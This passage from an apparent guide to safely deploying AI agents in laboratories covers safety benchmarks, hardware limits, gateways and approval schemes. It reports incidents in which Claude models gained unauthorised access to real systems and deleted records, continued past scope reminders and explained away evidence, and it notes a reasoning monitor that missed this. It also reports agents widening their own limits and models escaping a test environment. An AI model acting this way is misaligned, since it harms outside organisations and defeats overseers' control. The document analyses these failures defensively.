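The assessor should also count how often a person helped. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube, the agent, in Anthropic's account, found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. According to the essay, Tetsuwan's account adds that the system asked a person to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back. A laboratory that relied on Anthropic's account might leave such a run unattended overnight, when nobody would be there to move the plate.

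### What the safety benchmarks measure

A laboratory can look up a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, before connecting the model to anything. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety. It also described realistic laboratory situations and asked the models to identify the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. The best score was 86.55% on the written multiple-choice questions but only 67.85% on identifying hazards. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

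*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, highlights the finding that letting a model look up safety documents before it answers can make its answers worse. A laboratory that gives its agent a library of safety manuals should therefore test the agent with and without the library.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the work of a laboratory robot. It used photographs of 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, taken by four cameras on a real robot's head, torso and wrists. Experts helped assign each task to one of four levels of danger. The robot may proceed at the lowest level, should check its work at the second, should stop and alert somebody at the third, which includes broken glassware and possible leaks, and must refuse at the highest.

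The models first answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. Then they had to judge the danger, identify its causes and write a plan without answers to choose from. The table shows the results for some of the newest models tested, with GPT-4o for comparison. The last column gives the share of tasks at the two most dangerous levels that each model rated less dangerous than the experts did.

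| Who answered | Multiple-choice questions | Safety score (out of 100) | Serious danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 77% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.7% | 51.6 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

The safety score is the average of ten measures, six of which compare the model's list of hazards with the experts' list. GPT-5.2's score of 53.7 therefore does not mean that it would act safely 54% of the time. A model could lose many points by naming extra hazards and still choose a safe plan. The last column is more informative for an assessor. It shows that GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, underestimated serious danger less than half as often as GPT-5.2, though its overall score was slightly lower.

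GPT-4o refused 88% of the tasks at the highest level, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 83%. But when the right response was to stop and alert someone, GPT-4o did so in only 43% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 54%. A cracked flask or an open bottle is also far more common in a laboratory than an imminent explosion.

Sun, Chi and colleagues conclude that models have a "completion bias", a preference for finishing the task over following the safety rules. They base this on the high marks that a judging model, GPT-4o, gave plans for feasibility and safety even when the plans did not match the experts'. GPT-5.2 scored 86.6 from the judge, but its plans matched the experts' only half the time. The researchers acknowledge that a lenient judge may explain some of the gap. Safe plans that the experts hadn't thought of may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the people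 who took the test matched the experts 85% of the time.

Some of the researchers' other findings are easier to apply. The models tended to overlook transparent glassware, but sharper images helped them recognise both glassware and hazard symbols. Wrist cameras were better than distant ones for judging fine detail. Safety scores fell substantially when the researchers removed the explicit safety rules from the models' instructions. A laboratory can cheaply add a close-up camera and write its safety rules into the model's instructions.

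LABSHIELD came out in March 2026 and tested older models than Alt's SayDo tests, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between how well models answer questions and how safely they act is likely to remain in newer models, because its causes have little to do with any one model.

A model can answer every multiple-choice question about broken glass correctly and still fail to respond to a cracked flask in a laboratory. The questions make it clear that safety is the subject, and the correct answer is among the options. In the laboratory, the agent has to notice the crack in a camera image, unprompted, while it is busy with something else. It then has to recognise that the crack matters and interrupt a task that somebody wants finished. It may have to do all this after several hours of uneventful work.

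LABSHIELD tests some of them, but it grades written plans that no robot carries out. A low score is a good reason to reject a model or restrict it to harmless work, but a model that scores well still needs testing with the laboratory's own tools and instruments.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

A single model can also show a gap between what it knows and what it does. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems without any outsider influencing them. One model reached a security company's live database, and another downloaded a company's user data and deleted records.

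All four incidents happened during security tests. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access. The people running the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Their instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to touch.

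Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

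The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each output the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. In the rest, it described them as part of the simulation or did not address whether they were real.

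The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

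Reminders of the permitted scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Genentech's explanation about foam, however, remained effective for the rest of the run. One possible reason is that the explanation helped Claude finish its task, while the reminder made the task harder to finish.

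The other models failed differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as allowed. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

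Anthropic calls the two underlying faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and classifies both as misalignment. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they did or cooperated with other agents. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, it found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but it considers those results inconclusive. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

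Other incidents in 2026 did not depend on the same configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

### Why this matters for rehearsals

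Rehearsing in a digital copy of the laboratory, as AutoDNA does, is good practice, and the tests in this section and the previous one depend on simulated instruments. But rehearsal also teaches the agent that its mistakes cause no real damage. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an error in an agent's text can spread into a calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment. The agent may use similar tools for all three.

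Suppose an agent spends an afternoon developing a protocol on simulated instruments. A technician then switches the drivers to real instruments but leaves the session open to preserve what the agent has learned. The agent's notes still describe the liquid handler as simulated. The first signs of the change might be a slower arm, a noisier temperature reading or foam. An agent that reasoned as Mythos 5 did would take these as evidence that the simulation was unusually good.

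No published case shows this happening in a laboratory, but the precautions take little effort. The agent should start a new session when it moves to real equipment, with the approved protocol but without its working notes. The digital copy should run on a network that cannot reach the instruments, under an account the instruments do not accept. A configuration mistake would then result in a failed connection. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

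The driver can also state in every reply whether the instrument is live. A single announcement at the start of the run would probably not be enough, because the effect of the scope reminders faded quickly. The label has to come from the driver's actual connection, because a setting typed by hand could be wrong in the same way as the settings in Anthropic's tests. Telling an agent in rehearsal that its commands may move real equipment is also safer than promising that they can't.

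This uncertainty affects what a rehearsal can prove. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on a real system. An agent that notices it is being tested might instead take more care than usual, and so behave worse on a real system. A laboratory should investigate harmful behaviour in rehearsal as a fault. If the agent behaves well, the laboratory can move to the real equipment, starting with water and an empty gripper.

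Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. If a laboratory uses a second model to check the agent, that model should get information about whether the equipment is real from the network or the driver, not from the agent.

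### Two readings of the incidents

These incidents may have little bearing on laboratories, because the tests told the models to break into something, removed safeguards that customers' models have, and set no boundaries. None of this applies to a protein assay. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training and found no other case as severe. The behaviour may be less rare than that figure suggests, since most of those runs probably had no route to a real system.

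The other reading is that the security setting determined only what the models broke. They fixed on an early assumption, explained away the evidence against it, and kept working on a task they should have abandoned. A laboratory agent could do the same with a wrong belief about which tube it is holding. It would also have less room for error, because a patient's last sample can't be restored from a backup the way deleted records can. Noze observes that a mistake in a laboratory moves an arm or destroys hours of sample preparation, and that software isolation can't contain it.

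The first reading is right about the break-ins. A laboratory has no reason to expect its agent to attack a company while measuring protein, and the 30% and 80% rates don't measure how often an agent would ruin an assay. The tendency to press on is harder to dismiss, because LABSHIELD found hints of it in laboratory scenes unrelated to security. Nobody has measured it in a working laboratory. Until somebody does, the second reading is the better basis for deciding what to test, because the tests cost little and a laboratory that relies on the first reading has no protection if that reading is wrong.

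### Tests for an agent that should stop

Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and seemed partly simulated and partly real. It has since added such tests, and a laboratory can build harmless versions with simulated instruments.

One test gives the agent an assay that it cannot properly finish. The protocol calls for a reagent that has run out, but a similar one belonging to another experiment is in the next rack. The agent should report the shortage. If it uses the other reagent, it damages somebody else's work, even if its own result is good. The assessor can repeat the test with a failed calibration or a missing sample to see whether the agent invents a way around those problems too.

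The agent also needs an easy way to give up. In one set of replays, Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end a task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When replayed from the moment it found its target offline, the model ended the task every time, within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A laboratory can provide a "stop and report" tool and say in the instructions that using it is an acceptable result. It should then run the assay that cannot be finished, both with and without the tool.

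Another test changes the facts partway through. The agent begins with a rack of dye, and after an hour the driver reports that the rack now holds irreplaceable patient samples. The assessor checks the next few commands to see whether the agent slows down, asks, or carries on. The assessor can also give a fresh copy of the model the same driver message as a question. If the fresh copy identifies the danger and the working agent did not, the problem lies in how the agent behaves during a long task, and adding more safety training material to its instructions may not fix it.

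These tests have to last as long as the work they represent. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Early in its run, Mythos 5 often acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it did the most harm, it almost never acknowledged this. A ten-minute trial would have shown only its most cautious behavior, so an agent that will work overnight needs at least a few overnight tests.

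## Set limits that the agent cannot change

An agent that passes every overnight test can still send a dangerous command the following night, because tests only sample its behaviour. The laboratory therefore also needs limits that hold whatever the agent decides. Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". A human operator may run a furnace every day without authority to raise its maximum temperature or bypass its thermal fuse.

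In their view, instructions in a prompt are not a safety boundary, because the model may misread or misapply them. Explicit rules are still worth writing, since the models in the LABSHIELD tests planned more safely with them. But "never heat above 80 °C" in a prompt only makes a dangerous request less likely, and the heater will carry out any request it receives. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, found that prompt prohibitions stopped only some of an agent's attempts to widen its own settings. A check in the tool that saved those settings stopped all of them, but it covered only that tool.

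CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies' reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and that it can invent plausible but false information. The advice is for owners of critical infrastructure and doesn't bind research laboratories, but the same reasons apply to them.

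The agent can still make scientific decisions, such as choosing between 60 and 65 °C when both are within the limit. A person, a fixed program or a physical device should make safety decisions, such as whether a pressure alarm is false, a vessel is cool enough to open, or a limit can be relaxed. A second language model that reviews the agent's plans can add protection, but it also shouldn't be the last check before something dangerous moves.

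### Where to put a limit

Du and colleagues would put limits on travel, speed, acceleration, exposure and command rate in the firmware or control system wherever possible, and in tool code otherwise. The table shows five places where a laboratory could enforce an 80 °C limit on a heated vessel.

| Place | What it stops | Errors that get past it | Intruders who get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool code | A request above 80 °C through that tool | A developer enters the limit in the wrong unit, or a script uses another route | Anyone who can edit the tool or reach the driver directly |
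| Driver | The same request from any program that uses the driver | A technician enters a wrong limit, or someone uses the manufacturer's own software | Anyone who controls the driver's computer |
| Control-system gateway | Any change from the agent's computer to a setting that isn't on an approved list | A wrong value for a setting that is on the list | Anyone on a computer that bypasses the gateway, or who can edit the list |
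| Firmware | A value outside the instrument's range, from any program | A value that the instrument can withstand but the sample can't | Anyone who can change the configuration or install altered firmware |
| Thermal fuse or other physical interlock | Overheating, whatever the software requests | A fuse with the wrong rating, or one that a technician has bridged | Someone who can touch the machine |

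A limit close to the hardware covers more routes, but it is based on less information about the experiment. The firmware may allow 150 °C because the vessel can withstand it, while only the tool code or the scheduler has a record that the vessel currently contains living cells. The laboratory therefore needs a wide limit near the hardware to protect people and equipment, and a narrower one higher up to protect the sample.

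The two limits should not depend on the same file, or one typing error could defeat both. *PLCBench* (2026), a study of AI agents and industrial controllers, similarly advises that independent safety mechanisms for the most serious hazards should not rely on values that other programs can change through the controller's ordinary interface.

An agent can also weaken a limit without changing the number. The protection that the limit of 80 gives depends on its unit, the sensor's calibration, and the record of what the vessel contains. Only a person's account should be able to change these. An assessor can check this by logging in to a test instrument with the agent's account and trying to change each one, which should fail every time.

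A command outside the limits should be blocked before it reaches the hardware. Each refusal should be logged and should give a reason, so that the agent can correct a mistake. Several refusals in a row at the same limit may mean that the instrument has been described badly or that the agent is trying to get around the limit, and a person should find out which.

### A gateway that is read-only by default

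When the agent requests a reading or a change, the EPICS gateway that Du and colleagues recommend looks up the setting's name in a list and does one of three things:

- If the name isn't on the list, the gateway doesn't pass on the request, so the agent can't even read the value.
- If the name is on the list with the default permission, the agent can read the value but can't change it.
- If staff have marked the name as writable for the current workflow, the gateway also passes on changes.

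A workflow that focuses an X-ray beam might read dozens of values but need to change the position of only one motor. Staff would make that position writable for the workflow and read-only again afterwards. The gateway can also log the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's and cap the number of commands per minute, which would slow an agent stuck in a loop. Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the tools as a second layer.

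A list of permitted settings is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because someone will notice if a needed setting is left off the permitted list and the agent can't finish its work, while a dangerous setting left off the forbidden list stays available to the agent, perhaps for years. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley with roughly 10,000 key readings and settings. The agent's software supports both kinds of list and a permitted range for each setting, and its scripts are read-only unless an operator approves otherwise.

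The gateway's list controls which settings the agent can change but not whether the new values are sensible, so the permitted settings still need ranges. An entry that covers everything to do with a motor would let the agent change the motor's limits as well as its position. The assessor should check the list for such entries, then try to contact the control system from the agent's computer without going through the gateway. A laboratory without EPICS can get much of the same protection from OPC UA access rules or a dedicated computer that filters commands.

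Some agents, such as one that only analyses plate readings, need no access to the equipment network. For these, CISA and its partners encourage having the equipment network send data out to the AI system, with no persistent connection back in.

A laboratory can also begin with a read-only agent and add commands gradually. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes such a plan for a particle detector at CERN. The first version could only read measurements, alarms and documents. Later versions would offer a few prepared procedures, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards, with limits on every value. Ordinary software would check the detector's state before each procedure and block it if, for example, another alarm was active. The plan has no results yet, but it would give staff time to see what the agent would do before they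 let it control anything.

### Safe-SDL's operating domains

Limits on single settings can't express a rule such as "80 °C is safe with the vent open and dangerous with it closed". *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, deals with this by defining an "operational design domain", the set of states in which a laboratory's automated equipment may operate. It adapts the idea from self-driving cars, whose domain is the set of conditions they were designed for, such as dry motorways in daylight.

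A state, written *x*, lists everything relevant to safety: temperatures, pressures, the positions of machines and materials, and how far the procedure has got. Each safety rule becomes a function *c*(*x*) that must be zero or less. For the 80 °C limit, the function is *T* − 80. At 70 °C it equals −10, so the vessel meets the rule, and at 83 °C it equals 3, which breaks the rule. Other functions can describe areas the robot arm may not enter, materials that must stay apart, or steps that must happen in order. The domain contains only the states that satisfy every rule.

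Before a command runs, Safe-SDL's software reserves the equipment and records its state. It simulates the command in a digital copy of the laboratory, checks the result against the rules, and only then sends the command to the hardware. It monitors the sensors during execution and then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. The simulation covers the whole process because a reaction that starts and ends at 40 °C may reach a dangerous temperature in between.

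In the paper's example, an agent tries to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this.

The evidence for Safe-SDL as a whole is thin. The paper presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it and doesn't report how often the simulation was right. Its other support comes from benchmarks in which models missed hazards, which show why a laboratory needs such a framework, and from systems that other groups built, which suggest that parts of it are practical. Neither shows that the framework prevents accidents, and the paper leaves results from deployments to a later version. An assessor can use Safe-SDL to write rules down precisely, but shouldn't accept a claim of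 following it as proof that a laboratory is safe.

### How a barrier condition works

An operating domain separates safe states from unsafe ones, but a heater that runs at full power until 79.9 °C will probably overshoot an 80 °C limit, because the heating element stays hot after it switches off. Safe-SDL therefore adds control barrier functions, an established method from control theory that limits how quickly a system can approach the edge of its safe region.

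For the heated vessel, the margin is *h* = 80 − *T*. The condition is that the margin may not shrink faster than γ*h*, where γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The temperature may therefore rise no faster than:

*dT/dt* ≤ γ(80 − *T*)

With γ at 0.1 per minute, the cap is 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per minute at 70 °C, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C, and zero at 80 °C. A vessel that always heats as fast as the cap allows takes about 16 minutes to get from 70 to 78 °C and never reaches 80 °C. A higher γ allows faster heating but leaves less time to correct a problem.

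If the agent requests 0.5 °C per minute at 70 °C, the controller passes the request on unchanged. If it requests 3 °C per minute, the controller applies 1 °C per minute, the closest rate the condition permits. This keeps the experiment going, but the sample takes longer to warm up. The driver has to report the applied rate, or the agent will record the wrong heating rate with its results. If the heating rate matters to the result, refusing the command may be better than adjusting it.

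The cap applies to the total rate of temperature rise, including heat from the reaction. Suppose a reaction warms the vessel by 0.5 °C per minute on its own. At 78 °C, turning the heater off isn't enough, and the vessel needs cooling of at least 0.3 °C per minute. Without cooling, the vessel can't meet the condition above 75 °C, where the cap falls below 0.5 °C per minute. The method guarantees safety only if the equipment can always take an action that satisfies the condition, so the assessor should compare the cooling capacity with the most heat the reaction could release.

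The controller must also repeat the calculation often. If it sets the rate to 1 °C per minute at 70 °C and then freezes for 15 minutes, the vessel will reach 85 °C. The heater should therefore switch off when updates stop arriving. Safe-SDL places these calculations on dedicated hardware close to the instrument, so they don't depend on a connection to a language model in a distant data centre.

### A faulty sensor

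A barrier condition uses the measured temperature, which may differ from the real one. The table shows the limit on the heating rate, in °C per minute, for the same vessel with a correct sensor and with each of two faulty ones.

| Real temperature | Correct sensor | Sensor reads 5 °C low | Sensor stuck at 70 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 75 °C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 78 °C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
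| 80 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 85 °C | Must cool by at least 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the sensor reads 5 °C low, the vessel can approach 85 °C while the log shows it approaching 80 °C. If the sensor is stuck, a vessel at 70 °C could pass the limit after ten minutes and keep heating. The controller applies the limit correctly in both cases, so a review of its calculations would find no error. An intruder who can alter the sensor reading could therefore bypass the limit without changing it.

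A safety margin compensates for an error of known size. If the sensor may read up to 5 °C low, the laboratory can set the software limit to 75 °C. A stuck sensor has no maximum error, so it needs another remedy, such as a second sensor and a rule that stops the heater when the two readings differ by more than a few degrees. Software can also raise an alarm if the heater has been on for several minutes and the reading hasn't changed. The thermal fuse is still necessary because it responds to heat directly.

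Two sensors of the same type may fail together, for instance if the liquid level drops and leaves both in air. Safe-SDL recommends using different kinds of measurement. In a chemistry case it cites, an automated system made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as its target. The system's mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by mass, couldn't tell the two apart, so the system continued with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a second technique that detects differences in molecular structure. Nobody was hurt, but the same error could cause any safety rule that depends on knowing what is in the vessel to fail.

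### Steps that are safe alone and dangerous together

An agent may have permission to heat a vessel and to close its vent. If it does both, pressure builds, although neither command is unusual and the temperature never exceeds its limit. *PLCBench* therefore recommends guarding hazardous regions as well as extreme values.

The simplest remedy is a rule that covers several devices, such as "no heating while the vent is closed". Du and colleagues include forbidden combinations of instrument states among the limits that belong in the control system, and RABIT's rules about robot arms and doors work similarly. Such rules are predictable and easy to test, and an electrician can sometimes wire them directly into the equipment. But they protect only against combinations that somebody thought of. Twenty devices make 190 pairs, and some hazards involve three devices. The people who wrote the harm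 list can help by working backwards from each serious accident to the combinations that would cause it.

A limit on each command can't prevent dangers that build up through repetition. An agent that may add up to 5 millilitres at a time will overfill an empty 40-millilitre vessel on the ninth full addition unless the total is also limited. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes such limits on a working air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. All the agent's changes pass through one piece of software, which checks whether the setting is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has changed something recently. It then checks the size of the step, the total change over the past hour, the cumulative change, and the time since the last change. After writing the value, the software reads it back. It logs refused commands as well as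 accepted ones.

The agents brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 live runs, so these restrictions left enough freedom for useful work. The runs did not test dangerous requests. A laboratory that adopts the method should track the total for each vessel, because two agents could overfill a vessel together even if each stayed within its own limit.

A digital copy of the laboratory can catch unsafe combinations of commands that nobody listed, provided it models the relevant physics. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system from Google that keeps a lasting record of every container's position, contents and volume. Before a group of commands runs, VERID copies this record and tries the commands on the copy, checking for collisions, empty or overflowing wells, and chemicals brought together against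 its rules.

In one test, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips for mixing and took its samples four at a time. But VERID's simulation didn't include how liquids cling and settle. In a series of dilutions, dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells, and each transfer carried forward about 70% of it instead of the planned 50%. In another test, dye left on the inside of the tips added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. Measurements revealed both problems after the simulation had approved the commands.

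Delley and colleagues used only food dye and water, so their tests don't show whether VERID's chemical rules would prevent a dangerous reaction. The missed dye shows that a sample's record can become wrong even when every command succeeds. If the dye had been a reactive chemical, the record would have understated the amount in the well.

Records are still the only one of these remedies that can connect today's step with something that happened to the sample last week, such as contact with a flammable solvent. The agent should be able to read them, but only a sensor or a person should be able to record that a vessel is empty or a sample is harmless. Cross-device rules are the best protection against the worst known combinations because they need the least information. Running totals suit anything that accumulates, and a digital copy is most useful for geometry and volumes. The laboratory should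 measure a sample again before any hazardous step that depends on the sample's history.

### What tight limits cost

An agent that may take only the steps an engineer has listed offers little advantage over a script. QuEra's agents improved the laser's recovery program by trying changes that nobody had specified, and narrow limits could have prevented that. Staff are also tempted to widen or bypass limits that often block harmless work.

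*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory's instrument identifies the chemicals in a thin film by blasting away its surface with ions, so a bad measurement destroys the spot it was meant to measure. The researcher explains the study in ordinary language, and the agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, writes the plan and the safety limits, which the researcher reviews before the run. A conventional program then enforces the limits, and the agent can't change them on its own.

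During the run, the program pauses after each measurement, and the agent chooses one of four responses:

- accept the measurement and continue
- correct a setting by a fixed formula and measure again at a spare location
- repeat the measurement once with the same settings
- stop and wait for a person

The agent can control the instrument only through the operations offered by a small set of tools. Hardware interlocks and a supervising researcher provide further protection.

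Ievlev and colleagues tested the system on four films in an 8.1-hour session with 35 measurements. The plan assumed that one ion beam setting would suit every film, and it called for 50 to 60 data points through each. The second film gave 48 points, the third 66 and the fourth 45. The formula multiplies the current setting by the measured number of points and divides by the target. With a target of 55, it changes the original setting of 11 to about 10, 13 and 9, the values the agent used. Without these corrections, three of the four films would have fallen outside the required range.

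Part of the instrument's ion source also failed during the run. The agent repeated the affected measurement, saw that the signal was still about 30% too low, and stopped for help before using more of the sample. An operator realigned the source, and nobody had to touch the instrument for the last 6.7 hours.

Ordinary software could have done most of this. Twenty-one of the 35 measurements met every criterion, and the three corrections came from the formula. The researchers later wrote a rule-based program that reproduced the agent's decisions from the recorded data, but by then they knew what had gone wrong. The agent's main advantage was that it recognised a fault the plan hadn't covered, and even then it was allowed only to stop. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted actions is a good compromise for measurements that can't be repeated. It suits open-ended exploration less well, because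 the useful next step may not be on the list.

The run shows that an agent can do useful work within strict limits on one instrument, but it didn't test those limits against an agent trying to get past them. The run also shows why a person has to check limits that an agent writes. The agent's first plan gave the sample stage a range of heights that excluded every measurement position, and the researchers corrected it during review. That mistake would have stopped the experiment at once, but a range that was too wide could have gone unnoticed until something hit the stage. The laboratory should therefore keep its own outer limits in firmware or hardware, where the agent's plan can't replace them.

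## Decide which actions need a person's approval

Some permitted actions are serious enough that a person should approve them first. An agent can stay within every limit and still use up the last tube of a patient's blood, or fire a laser while a technician is aligning a mirror. Approval should never loosen a limit, so a heater with an 80 °C cut-out should stop at 80 °C even if someone has approved 95 °C.

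People can't approve every action, however. At ten seconds each, approving all 11,382 hardware operations in AutoDNA's data-storage cycle would take almost 32 hours. A laboratory therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval, and what the agent does while it waits.

### Approving each change, each hazard or a whole plan

Angelopoulos and colleagues let the agent built into the EOS scheduler run read-only tools immediately, but it needs the user's approval to run any tool that changes something. This rule is easy to explain, and nobody has to work out in advance which changes are dangerous. It suits the first weeks of a project, when staff are still learning what the agent does and are usually at the screen.

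One approval can cover many actions, though. The EOS agent can submit a single task, a protocol or a whole campaign, in which an optimiser picks the settings for each experiment, so a user who approves a campaign is approving settings that haven't been chosen yet. EOS draws each protocol as a diagram that the user can edit, which makes a missing step easier to notice, but someone still has to read the optimiser's Python code separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the agent wrote a correct protocol at the first attempt in 97% of 65 trials in simulated laboratories, but they didn't measure how carefully users read what they approved.

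Requiring approval by hazard class lets people focus on actions that could injure someone or destroy something. Zhu and colleagues designed LAP to work this way. Someone has to classify the actions beforehand, and a dangerous action wrongly placed in a class that needs no approval will go ahead without review. A system from the Duke Quantum Center and the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab) instead sets a formal boundary for each operation between what a person authorises and what the agent may do alone. Its agent writes control code for trapped-ion experiments.

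A laboratory can also approve a procedure and a budget in advance and refer only meaningful departures to a person, as the essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends. Suppose the Carnegie Mellon team had approved a plan with up to three plates, a top concentration of 50 to 200 micrograms per millilitre, and a rerun only when the fit was worse than 0.9. The agent's actual rerun, which lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100, would have been within the plan, but a fourth plate or a different dye would have needed a person's approval.

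The hard part, as the essay points out, is deciding before the run what counts as a departure from the protocol. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, quotes a scientist who would put a default in the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This default is sensible because nobody has to foresee every departure, but it works only if the agent notices that it is departing from the protocol. The scheduler, not the agent, should therefore compare each command with the approved plan.

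Software can enforce the budget too, as LAP's spending caps would. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an X-ray scan costs $8. With a cap of $100, the instrument would run 12 scans for $96 and reject the thirteenth. Money is a poor measure of the value of a patient's last sample, so the plan should count irreplaceable samples separately.

Most laboratories will probably do best with an approved plan for routine work and individual approval for the few actions that could injure someone or destroy something irreplaceable. A plan lets the agent work through the night, which is often the reason for using an agent, and it keeps approval requests few enough that people can read them properly.

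### LAP's four safety classes

LAP has the most detailed published scheme for individual approvals. Each action that an instrument offers belongs to one of four classes, and the laboratory states the action's class in the instrument's signed description.

| Class | Actions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | Nothing, because these must always work |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and harmless actions | No approval |
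| S2 | Actions that use up an irreplaceable sample, cost a lot or are hard to reverse | A person's approval, or a standing permission for that kind of action |
| S3 | Hazardous actions, such as those involving lasers, high voltage, high pressure, radiation or a robot near people | Approval signed by a designated safety authority, and confirmation from the instrument that its interlocks are in place |

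Assigning actions to classes takes judgment. Zhu and colleagues put their example of an X-ray scan in S1, although radiation is on the S3 list and, according to the instrument's description, the scan consumes sample. They probably chose S1 because the machine has interlocks on its shutter and door, and the powder is easy to replace. If a technician bypassed the door switch, the same scan would belong in S3, so a laboratory should review the classes whenever it changes an instrument's protections.

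Zhu and colleagues want S3 requests to be rare. In a laboratory with a robot arm beside an open bench, every movement could count as S3 while somebody is in the room. Fencing off the arm would reduce the number of requests by making its movements less dangerous. Relabelling the movements as S1 would also reduce the number, but only by hiding the danger.

### One laser request from start to finish

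A LAP approval is a token, a small signed record that permits one action. Zhu and colleagues' example of an S3 action is laser annealing, which heats a material with a laser. With invented values, a request would go as follows:

1. The agent asks the laser station to anneal a sample at 5 watts for 20 seconds.
2. The station's software checks the values against the instrument's limits and confirms that its calibration is current. The request passes, but the action is in class S3 and has no token, so the software puts the task on hold.
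3. The software sends back a request for authorisation, which goes to the laboratory's safety officer. It must show the power and duration in readable form, along with the hazard class and any side effects.
4. The officer checks the request and signs a token.
5. The agent passes the token to the station. The software checks the signature, the expiry time and the interlocks, makes sure that nobody has used the token before, and compares it with the task on hold. If everything matches, the laser fires.

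The token contains these details:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 4471 | Shows whether the agent has already used the token |
| Task | Anneal 12 | Ties the approval to one task |
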